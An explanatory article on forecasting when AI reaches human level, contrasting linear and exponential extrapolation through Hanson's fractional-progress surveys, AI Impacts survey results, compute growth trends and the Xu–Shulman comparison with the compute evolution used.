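# Linear intuition and exponential growth in forecasts of AI capabilities

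## Linear and exponential change in AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI capabilities are estimates of when AI systems will be able to do particular tasks, including when they will match people at those tasks (human-level AI). No experiment can determine these dates in advance, so forecasters extrapolate from past progress, and the difficulty is deciding what it means for progress to continue as before.

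One forecasting method starts from an estimate of how much of the distance to human-level AI a field has already covered. Suppose researchers think their field covered 10% of the distance in the last 20 years. At the same pace, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years. The economist Robin Hanson has drawn forecasts of several centuries from estimates of this kind. Critics reply that the computing power, money and techniques behind the progress were multiplying during that period, so future progress should be much faster and the forecast dates are far too late.

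### Adding and multiplying

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor. A quantity that starts at Q stands at Q + at after t years if it gains an amount a each year, or at Q × gᵗ if it multiplies by a factor g each year. Exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account that pays 1% interest, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast.

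Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over short periods. An investment of $100 that returns 10% a year gains $10 in the first year. Someone who expects it to gain another $10 every year would predict $120 after two years, when the actual value is $121. They would predict $200 after ten years and $600 after fifty, when the actual values are $259 and $11,739.

An exponentially growing quantity takes the same time to double however large it has become. This doubling time equals log 2 divided by log g, where g is the yearly growth factor. For growth of 10% a year, g is 1.1 and the doubling time is 7.3 years. Each doubling adds as much as had accumulated before it, which is why exponential growth looks slow at first and explosive later, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes in discussing AI models.

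Growth over many doublings is easier to count in factors of ten, called orders of magnitude. A rise from 1 to 1,000 is three orders of magnitude, and the base-ten logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The logarithm of Q × gᵗ is log Q + t log g, which increases by the same amount every year. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and its slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year.

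### Ten percent of the way to $10 billion

Critics of the straight-line method illustrate their objection with an investment of one dollar that grows at 10% a year. After about 217 years it is worth $1 billion, and its owner wants to predict when it will reach $10 billion. Because $1 billion is ten percent of $10 billion, the owner multiplies the elapsed time by ten and predicts a total of 2,174 years. The investment actually reaches $10 billion in year 241, only 24 years after it reached $1 billion, so the prediction is too long by a factor of nine.

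The share is calculated correctly, but it is a mistake to assume that the remaining $9 billion will accumulate at the average pace of the first billion. The investment now earns $100 million a year and will soon earn more.

The same method works when it is applied to the logarithm of wealth. Going from $1 to $10 billion is an increase of ten orders of magnitude, each of which takes about 24 years. On this measure, the owner is 10% of the way when the dollar has become $10, and multiplying those 24 years by ten gives the right answer (241.6 years before rounding). At $1 billion, the owner is 90% of the way. A straight-line forecast for the same investment can therefore be exact or wildly wrong, depending on whether the forecaster applies it to the logarithm of wealth or to wealth itself.

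The example is simpler than any real forecast of AI. The growth rate never changes, the target is a known sum, and wealth and target are measured in the same unit. A forecaster of human-level AI has none of these advantages and has to argue for a choice of measure, which the investor can look up.

### Kurzweil's two views

The criticism that people forecast exponential technological progress as if it were linear predates the current AI boom. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of technological progress with a "historical exponential" view, and blamed the intuitive one for most bad long-range forecasts. He argued that a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight and that recent experience dominates people's memories, so they get used to the current pace and assume it will continue for the next 10 or 100 years.

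He gave the case of a Nobel laureate who had told a panel that self-replicating nanoscale machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted a hundred years as a measure of the work, at the pace of 2001. But he believed that the pace was doubling every decade, and so he expected the work to take 25 calendar years. (A steady doubling every ten years actually gives about 30. Kurzweil also held that the acceleration was itself accelerating.)

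Another of his examples shows why people might miss such growth in its early stages. In the 1980s the internet quadrupled in two years, from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes, and the general public did not notice. A decade later it again quadrupled in two years, from 20 million to 80 million nodes, and the effect was conspicuous.

Kurzweil's essay makes one claim about how people judge exponential growth and another about whether technology progresses exponentially, and evidence for one does little to support the other. Psychologists have tested the first kind of claim in the laboratory. The second is a historical claim, and Kurzweil's case for it is strong mainly where he has a unit of measurement. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found exponential or faster growth, but "a century of progress" has no comparable unit. A common objection,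 which *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* repeats about his later book, is that he picked technologies that fit his law and left out many that did not. For forecasts of AI, the broad law matters less than what goes into AI progress and how fast those inputs grow.

### How fast the inputs grow

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three inputs: compute, algorithmic advances and data. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute requires money and hardware, and researchers develop the better algorithms.

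The best-documented of these is training compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on November 5, that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000× in total. The 90% interval for the yearly rate is 4× to 6×. The growth comes from running more chips in parallel, training for longer and using better chips. The cost of training rises 3.5× a year, while the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the 5× growth in compute, although the figures cover somewhat different years.

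Spending by individual companies has grown just as steeply. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Growth has varied a good deal around these averages. Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but they are likely to stop adding to it soon. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. Developers could make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster than they do now.

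Algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, is much harder to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on one scale, gives a central estimate of 6× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the published estimates and finds error bars from 1.1× to 300× a year. Its best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and it notes that this guess might change from day to day. Data are scarce because developers often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach top scores on any one test.

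Some better algorithms save a larger share of compute when developers use more of it. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Part of the progress credited to better algorithms may therefore come from growth in compute, and would shrink if that growth slowed.

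The number of researchers is rising too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites growth of roughly 140% a year in the headcount of AI laboratories since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Growth of 140% multiplies headcount by 2.4, because the increase is added to the original 100%. The table compares the main rates in the three forms that forecasters use.

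| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | Epoch AI |
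| Staff at AI laboratories | 2.4× | 9.5 months | 0.38 | Tadepalli |
| Algorithmic progress (best guess) | 10× | 3.6 months | 1.0 | Epoch AI |

More efficient algorithms have the same effect as extra chips, so researchers often multiply compute by the gain from algorithmic progress and call the product effective compute. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. They round the result, 11.25, down to 10× a year, which they regard as conservative. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Epoch AI's figures of 5× for training compute and 10× for algorithms would give 50× a year, and the total after ten years would be nearly 10 million times larger. Any extrapolation of an exponential trend has this problem, because a modest disagreement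 about the yearly factor also compounds.

### Three parts of the suspected error

Critics of the straight-line forecast make three claims: the forecaster judges progress as a share of the way to human-level AI, the forecaster extends that share in a straight line, and the inputs that produced the progress grow exponentially, so the coming years will bring far more of them than past years did. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the other two are right.

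The estimated share of the distance covered may itself be wrong, and better extrapolation cannot correct that error. "Ten percent" of human-level ability has no agreed meaning, and a researcher who offers the figure might be counting solved problems, remaining obstacles, or nothing very definite. Small differences in the estimate greatly change the forecast. If a field covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, linear extrapolation gives 200 years for the whole distance; if it covered 5%, the result is 400 years.

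Extending the share in a straight line may be correct if experts already judge progress on something like a logarithmic scale, like the investor who says "ten percent" at $10. Some measures of AI ability rise in straight lines while the inputs multiply. Epoch AI reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024. But the slope for models without such reasoning was only 6 points a year, so a forecaster who had extended the earlier line would still have underestimated later progress.

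Genewein and colleagues point out that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in ability, exponential growth or anything in between. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability, ability grows linearly for as long as compute grows exponentially. The critics therefore cannot rely on the growth of compute alone and need to show that the experts' shares behave like the investor's dollars and not like their logarithm.

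Extending a straight line, even on a logarithmic scale, can also give dates that are too early. In 2023 the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 6× a year, and since 2024 it has grown about 2.5× a year. Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have given a forecast of 36× growth, while the later rate gives about 6×. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies similar reasoning to AI capabilities.

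An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. In the model of that 2025 paper, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a forecaster who extended the old trend through such a slowdown would predict milestones too early.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the current world economy in about six years. The paper calls this "not really a reasonable forecast". It notes that growth curves are often a series of stacked S-curves, each steep in the middle and flat at the end. A forecaster on the steep part of one curve cannot easily tell whether another will follow.

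## Estimating how much of the way to human-level AI has been covered

Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, before he became an economist. In 2012 he presented a paper at UAI, a conference on probability methods in AI, and the talks there made him wonder how far the field had come in twenty years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that it had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level abilities in the probability-related areas he knew best, without noticeable acceleration. A few other attendees with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

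Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to researchers he met at workshops, talks and private events. He wanted them to judge their own subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because people looking back can define a field around what went well. The *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, lists the answers.

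| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few UAI attendees | Probability methods | 5–10% | Steady |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | No answer |
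| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Speeding up |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slowing down |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing down |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Speeding up |
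| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Speeding up |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Speeding up |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | No answer |

Hanson's sample is small, about 15 people he happened to meet. All four reports of acceleration date from 2014 or later, and Kelley, Kautz and Legault each said it had happened in the few years before they answered. That timing matches the spread of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) after 2012. Hanson had already collected his first answers by then.

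### From a percentage to a date

Hanson turns these answers into a forecast by assuming that the pace stays constant. If a field has covered a share f of the distance in T years, the whole distance takes T/f years, and T/f − T years remain. The typical answers of 5–10% in 20 years therefore give totals of 200 to 400 years.

In 2012 Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy run by software emulations of human brains, he estimated more specifically that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human-level abilities. He thought a broadly capable AI would probably take longer because it needs most of them. The book's scenario requires brain emulation, which Hanson thought plausible in roughly a century, to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI.

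Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) objected that Hanson had relied on informal conversations instead of published surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years. It also argued that progress should speed up as the economy grows and AI research attracts more resources. Hanson's answer in the book is that extra research funding usually produces a much less than proportionate increase in progress, and he cited a study of agriculture. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) points out that he also cited a study of total research spending in 30 countries. Neither study is about AI, and diminishing returns alone would not justify a straight line. If a tenfold increase in funding only doubled the pace of research, the pace would still double with every further tenfold increase.

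AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies Hanson's division to each of his respondents' answers and counts the years remaining from 2020. The median is 372 years. If past trends continued, computing power would grow beyond any plausible need in that time. A single answer of 5% from 2012 gives exactly this figure, since 20 years divided by 5% is 400 years, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020.

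### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts and several academics tried the method on a larger group. In 2016 they wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Most questions went to random subsets of the researchers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) credits Hanson with the idea for one set of questions, which served as an indirect check on the dates researchers gave when asked directly.

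These respondents named the area they had worked in longest and how many years they had worked in it. They then considered three levels of progress: where the area was when they started (A), where it was when they answered (B), and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area studies (C). They estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered so far.

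AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses, leaving out those of 100% or more. It divided each person's years in the area by the fraction they gave, ignored any acceleration, and assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
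| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

The same method therefore gives dates more than three centuries apart, depending on who is asked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) also reports that 67% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career, while 10% chose the first half. If that acceleration continues, all the dates in the table are too late. However, the median career was only six years long, so a typical respondent was comparing two consecutive periods of about three years.

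The date of 2056 for the whole group looks reassuring because it matches the median answer to a direct question about high-level machine intelligence. The survey defined this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent put a 50% chance on it within 40 years of 2016.

But the two questions have different targets. Roughly human-level ability in the median subfield is a lower bar than superiority at every task, so it should come sooner. The direct answers also depended heavily on the wording, and 2056 matches only one of several. When AI Impacts asked other respondents how likely such machines were within 40 years, the median answer was 30% instead of 50%. Respondents who first considered particular jobs, and then the automation of all occupations, put the 50% point 90 years away.

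AI Impacts repeated the fraction question in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and again in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a median projection of 19 years for 2023, close to the 24 years that the direct question gave that year. The projection in 2016 had been 40 years, so if progress had been linear, it should have fallen to 33 years by 2023. It fell by 21 years instead of seven, about three times as fast as the method assumes, though part of the drop may have other causes because the samples contained different people.

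### What "5% of the way" could mean

Neither survey gave respondents a unit for the distance. One natural measure is the number of tasks that machines can do as well as people. If a subfield studies 100 tasks and machines can do ten of them that well, it is 10% of the way. This measure requires a fixed list of tasks and counts easy and hard tasks equally.

A researcher might instead ask how much of the necessary work is done. The ten solved tasks were probably the easiest, in which case the field has done less than 10% of the work. But the method that solved them might, with more computing power, also solve half of the others, in which case most of the work is already done. It is hard to know which is true until someone solves the remaining tasks.

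Many respondents may have put a number on a feeling that human-level AI was far away, without calculating it. Most of Hanson's respondents chose 5%, 10% or 20%, round figures that suggest this sort of judgement. Rounding matters most for the smallest answers, since changing 0.5% to 1% brings the forecast date forward by 2,000 years.

One pattern in the 2016 answers is hard to reconcile with careful measurement. AI Impacts compared respondents who gave their area as machine learning as a whole with those who named a narrower area, such as robotics. The implied median was 32 years for the whole field and 44 years for the narrower areas. If human-level machine learning includes human-level performance in each of its parts, the whole field should not reach that level before a typical part does.

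Answers to another question in the same survey hint at the scale researchers had in mind, and they favour Hanson more than his critics. Respondents read that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, then estimated how much less progress AI would have made if it had fallen by a factor of only 5. They should answer 75% less if they think progress is proportional to the computing power that a dollar buys, and 46% less if they think it is proportional to the logarithm of that power, because log 5 is 54% of log 20. The median of 64 answers was 50%, which is closer to the logarithmic prediction.

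These researchers seem to have judged progress much like the investor who counts orders of magnitude, so extending their percentages in a straight line is less of a mistake. But the evidence for this is weak. The question mentioned that a factor of 5 is around half as far on a log scale, which may have suggested the answer. The people who answered it were also not necessarily the ones who estimated what fraction of the way had been covered.

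It is also unclear what counts as a subfield. Bayesian Investor distinguishes between subfields that are sets of tasks, such as vision, and those that are guesses about the best route to intelligence, such as genetic algorithms. The median makes sense for sets of tasks, since a general AI has to do most of them, but much less sense for competing routes, because if one succeeds, little progress on the others may not matter. Hanson's list seems to include both kinds.

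Hanson himself later expressed doubts about people's sense of distance in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were making the news. He recalls that impressive demonstrations drew him into AI in 1983 because he thought human-level AI must be near, and he concludes, "We are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain." He meant this as a warning against optimism, but it also applies to a researcher's estimate that 5% of the way has been covered.

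His median date in that piece is about 2150, because human workers earn far more than machines and AI's share of pay is very low and rising very slowly. That share can at least be measured, but it may stay close to zero until AI systems are good enough to replace whole jobs, in which case it would behave like the investor's dollars. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, reject this kind of extrapolation, which they say gives timelines of centuries. They prefer to ask how many core capabilities an AI system needs for a very broad economic effect, and how many of those AI has gained in the last 10 or 15 years. Their method still requires someone to decide which capabilities to count.

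### Why long careers give late dates

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson justified asking only experienced researchers by appealing to construal-level theory. This psychological theory holds that when people think about something abstract and distant, they rely on simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, they may feel sure of a happy marriage in general while doubting that their present relationship will survive next week.

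Hanson argued that researchers tend to think abstractly when asked when AI will match people, but are reminded of all the obstacles they have failed to overcome when asked about twenty years of work on particular problems. Veterans can also list the simplifying assumptions behind an impressive result such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, while newcomers are more tempted to conclude that human-level AI is almost here.

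When AI Impacts compared his survey with its own, Hanson suggested that experience might explain the difference. Restricting the 2016 sample to people with at least 20 years in their area raised the median from 36 years to 142, which is still less than half of 372. But only eight people remained, so a 93% confidence interval for the median runs from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. Splitting the sample at ten years of experience gives larger groups, which show the same pattern more reliably.

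Part of the pattern may come from the arithmetic, because the remaining time, T × (1/f − 1), is proportional to how long the researcher has worked in the area. A researcher with six years in an area who reports 13% gets a forecast of 36 years from 2020, and one with 20 years who reports 12% gets 143 years. These forecasts almost exactly match the published medians for the whole group and for the veterans, so the gap could appear even if junior and senior researchers gave nearly the same percentages.

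If veterans and newcomers give similar percentages for periods of very different lengths, it may be because progress sped up. For example, a field with 100 units of distance to cover might have covered 4 units from 1996 to 2011 and 10 more by 2016. Someone who joined in 1996 has seen 14% of the distance covered in 20 years, and at that rate the rest would take another 123 years. Someone who joined in 2011 has seen 10 of the remaining 96 units, or about 10%, covered in five years, and at that rate the rest would take another 43. Their forecasts differ by 80 years even though they agree about the field's entire history.

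Alternatively, people may tend to say "about a tenth" whenever a goal seems distant, making little allowance for how long they have been watching. In that case, the veterans' later dates contain no information about AI.

Veterans do not seem to give later dates than newcomers when asked directly, as they should if they were more pessimistic about the future itself. Grace and colleagues tested whether seniority, in years since the start of the PhD, predicted a respondent's date for high-level machine intelligence, and found no reliable link (p = 0.47; chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about half the time). Hanson could answer that the direct question brings out the abstract thinking he distrusts in veterans too. Years since the start of the PhD are also a rough substitute for years in a subfield. Asking newcomers and veterans how much of the distance their area covered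 in the same recent decade would distinguish these explanations better, but neither survey did so.

### Three of Hanson's subfields in late 2026

Some of the answers can now be compared with what AI can do. For language processing, Cardie's 20% in the twenty years to 2013 implies that the field would be 33% of the way by 2026 and reach human level in 2093. Kautz's 10% implies 15% by 2026 and human level in 2196. In 2014 Peter Norvig, who agreed with Cardie, told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had become usable but that deeper question answering still had far to go. The language models of late 2026 answer difficult questions about long documents, translate between all the major languages and write working software from a description. It is hard to name an everyday text task at which the best of them are worse than an ordinary adult. The field may not have covered the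 whole distance, but it is hard to dispute that it has covered more than a third.

Mitchell's estimate of 5% for analogical reasoning implies 8.5% by 2026 and human level in 2392. She is known for work on letter puzzles of the form "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" In an informal trial in 2022, a commercial language model solved nine of ten such puzzles. Letter puzzles are a small part of analogy, and success at them does not establish human-level ability in general. But today's models also explain unfamiliar ideas by comparing them to familiar ones and apply methods from one problem to another, so they seem to be more than 8.5% of the way to human level.

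Robotic grasping is harder to judge. Extrapolated linearly, Dollar's answer of under 1% implies less than 1.6% by 2026 and human level no earlier than about the year 4000, but he also told Hanson that progress was speeding up, which a linear extrapolation ignores. Robots can now pick up many objects they have never handled before, but human hands remain quicker and more dependable across ordinary household tasks. Whether this amounts to 5% of the way or 50% depends on which of the meanings above one chooses.

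Language and analogy were separate subfields in 2012, but the same kind of system, a large neural network trained mostly on text, has since transformed both. Hanson's forecast treats each subfield as having to reach human level separately, at its own pace. He did say in the 2019 interview that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar. Deep learning changed the tools, and the money that followed changed the incentives. The survey's answers arguably described the two decades before 2012 well enough, but the forecast needed those conditions to last for centuries, and the survey included no question about whether they would.

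## The argument from growing computing power

Rapid growth in compute was one of the conditions that Hanson's forecast needed to last for centuries. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Mark Xu wrote up an argument, based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, about where that growth would lead if it did last that long. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A linear extrapolation assumes that the coming years will resemble the period the experts were judging.
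2. In that period, the compute available for AI research rose about a thousandfold in 20 years.
3. Another 372 years, the median from Hanson's survey, would therefore bring 18.6 more rises of that size.
4. The total is far more compute than evolution can have needed to produce human intelligence, so the extrapolation must be wrong.

Hanson would probably accept the first step, since his 2012 estimate was a century or more "at current rates of progress". The other steps require some arithmetic.

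### From 372 years to 10⁷⁶ operations

Multiplying by a thousand 18.6 times gives about 10⁵⁶. Xu and Shulman also did a more careful calculation that treats spending and the price of compute separately. They assumed that spending on the largest training run grows with the world economy, at 3.5% a year. Over 372 years that multiplies spending by about 360,000, which they rounded down to 10⁵. The price of a FLOP had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years. At that rate it would fall tenfold 48 times in 372 years, so each dollar would buy 10⁴⁸ times as much compute.

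The two factors multiply to 10⁵³. OpenAI's GPT-3, the frontier language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The largest training run at the end of the period would therefore use about 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

Over 20 years, the same two trends multiply compute by about 790, so "a thousandfold" is a fair rounding. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) instead estimates the training compute of individual milestone systems. Before 2010, that compute doubled about every 21 months, which amounts to roughly 2,500-fold growth in 20 years. The estimate is based on only 19 systems, and its 95% interval runs from 300-fold to 18,000-fold.

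Xu and Shulman also left out the fastest growth. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Most of that increase came from higher spending. At tenfold a year, compute would grow by 372 orders of magnitude instead of 53 over 372 years, so leaving this growth out favours Hanson.

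The table applies their method to other forecasts. Xu and Shulman calculated the totals for 372 and 142 years, dropping the fractions. The other two rows extend the same calculation.

| Forecast | Years from 2020 | Orders of magnitude from economic growth | Orders of magnitude from cheaper hardware | Largest training run, as a power of ten (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, median | 372 | 5.6 | 48.3 | 76.9 |
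| One answer of 10% in the 20 years to 2012 | 172 | 2.6 | 22.3 | 47.9 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the area | 142 | 2.1 | 18.4 | 43.6 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 28.2 |

The result for the whole 2016 sample, 10²⁸ FLOP, is not absurd, since it is only about 30 times the largest known training run today. Xu and Shulman object to that forecast because most of its respondents had short careers, during which spending on the largest models rose sharply, and nobody could keep increasing compute tenfold a year for another 30 years.

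### How much compute evolution used

Evolution produced human intelligence by blind search. Engineers with as much compute as that search used could in principle repeat it, so that amount is a rough upper limit on the compute human-level AI requires.

In a 2020 report on AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all nervous systems in evolutionary history performed around 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. The estimate leaves out the rest of the organism and its surroundings, which a simulation of evolution might also have to include.

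*Natural Intelligence* gives a much more generous count, treating every elementary chemical event in a living thing, such as the breaking of a bond, as one operation. It puts the current total for all life at 10³³ to 10³⁵ operations a second. At the higher rate, four billion years of life would come to about 10⁵² operations. A chemical event is not equivalent to a FLOP, but 10⁵² is 24 orders of magnitude below 10⁷⁶, so the conversion could be off by many orders of magnitude without closing the gap.

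A calculation from physics gives a similar answer. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At ordinary temperatures, all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth would supply enough energy for about 10⁵⁵ erasures, and a single FLOP on conventional hardware requires many erasures.

The case against 372 years therefore looks very strong, but it is weaker against the rest of Hanson's range, which runs from 5% to 10% in 20 years. At 10%, the result is about 10⁴⁸ FLOP, which is millions of times Cotra's figure but less than the chemical count. Halving the percentage roughly doubles the number of thousandfold rises still to come, and so adds almost 30 orders of magnitude. Much of the absurdity comes from using 5% rather than 10%.

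Xu and Shulman call the 2016 veterans' figure of 10⁴³ FLOP "more arguable but still extremely high". They note that engineers can design things deliberately, which should save a lot of compute, and that deep learning has so far improved with scale much faster than such a requirement would suggest. These are good reasons to think the figure is too high, but they do not rule it out.

Even if developing AGI required about as much computation as evolution, it might not take centuries. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* discusses a version of Cotra's forecast in which the chance that developers can afford that much compute reaches 50% around 2090. This projection allows for better algorithms as well as cheaper hardware.

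One objection is that evolution was lucky. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so its success on Earth does not show that it was likely. But for luck to justify the 10⁷⁶ figure, even on the chemical count, evolution would have to fail on about 10²⁴ Earths for each success. Shulman had examined this problem in a 2012 paper with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He and Xu doubt that evolution needed that much luck, partly because similar abilities evolved several times in separate lineages. Octopuses and crows can also solve problems, and humans would exist even if they couldn't, so the need for observers does not explain those animals' abilities.

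### Whether compute sets the pace

This argument assumes that AI progress depends on compute. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the argument for his newsletter and found it persuasive, noted that someone could deny this. Perhaps researchers would not know how to build human-level AI even with infinite compute. They might need ideas that take a certain number of years to find, however fast computers are.

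On this view, progress of 5% in 20 years reflects how quickly people think. The 10⁷⁶ FLOP would be available in 2392, but human-level AI would not require them, so the comparison with evolution would prove nothing. Shah himself mostly thinks that a large enough amount of compute would be sufficient for human-level AI. Repeating evolution is the crudest way to use that compute. It would replace most of the ideas people would otherwise need with brute-force search, although someone would still have to build a suitable environment and decide what to select for.

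Hanson cannot easily use this defence, because he has argued that inputs determine the pace of progress. He has suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which researchers cannot explore until hardware improves. He has also restated his forecast of three centuries as twenty doublings of the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years. If emulations of human brains arrived after ten doublings and the economy then doubled every month, he reasoned, the remaining ten would take ten months.

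Xu takes this passage as evidence that Hanson's forecast is about growth in inputs, which seems right. If the ideas needed for AI took a fixed number of years to develop, a faster-growing economy would not make AI arrive sooner. But Hanson counts doublings of the economy, and twenty doublings make it only about a million times larger. He could believe that AI needs a much larger economy, and the research that comes with it, without accepting that it needs 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

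However, his conversion creates a problem for his own dates. If progress follows inputs, a period in which AI's inputs grow much faster than the economy should count for more than its length in years, and compute for AI has grown that fast since about 2010.

### Growth that cannot last

Xu and Shulman acknowledge that their 372-year extrapolation, which needs 48 orders of magnitude of improvement, goes past physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that the number of operations chips perform per unit of energy can rise by about two orders of magnitude with current technology, and by about six in total if chips approach Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further.

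Spending is also limited. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. A training run costing 1% of the world economy's annual output, or a little over $1 trillion, would be more than 2,000 times as expensive. Combined with a millionfold gain from better chips, that increase in spending would allow about three more thousandfold increases in the computing power used for training.

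Someone who expects late dates could argue from this that the straight-line forecast is too early. If each thousandfold rise in computing power covers 5–10% of the distance, three more would cover only another 15–30%, and progress would then slow to the rate that better algorithms alone could sustain.

But the defender still assumes the percentage that led to the absurd total. If human-level AI takes no more compute than evolution used, some of the remaining thousandfold rises must cover much more than 5%. The objection does count against early dates that ignore a slowdown. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, which imply slower growth. This moves the date when AI completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033.

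### Chimpanzees and the last stretch

If 5% per thousandfold rise cannot hold all the way, then either experts have underestimated the early progress or progress will speed up later. Xu and Shulman favour the second explanation. They argue that progress, as experts judge it, is "end-loaded", meaning that the last few orders of magnitude of input will seem to cover far more of the distance than the first few did.

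They compare chimpanzees with humans, whose brains are less than ten times as large but who are far more capable. If researchers built an AI with the abilities of a chimpanzee, people would probably rate it well below 90% of the way to human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared only after more than 99% of the history of life had passed and more than 90% of the growth in brain size had occurred. An observer who extended evolution's progress in a straight line would have predicted that human intelligence would arrive billions of years later than it did.

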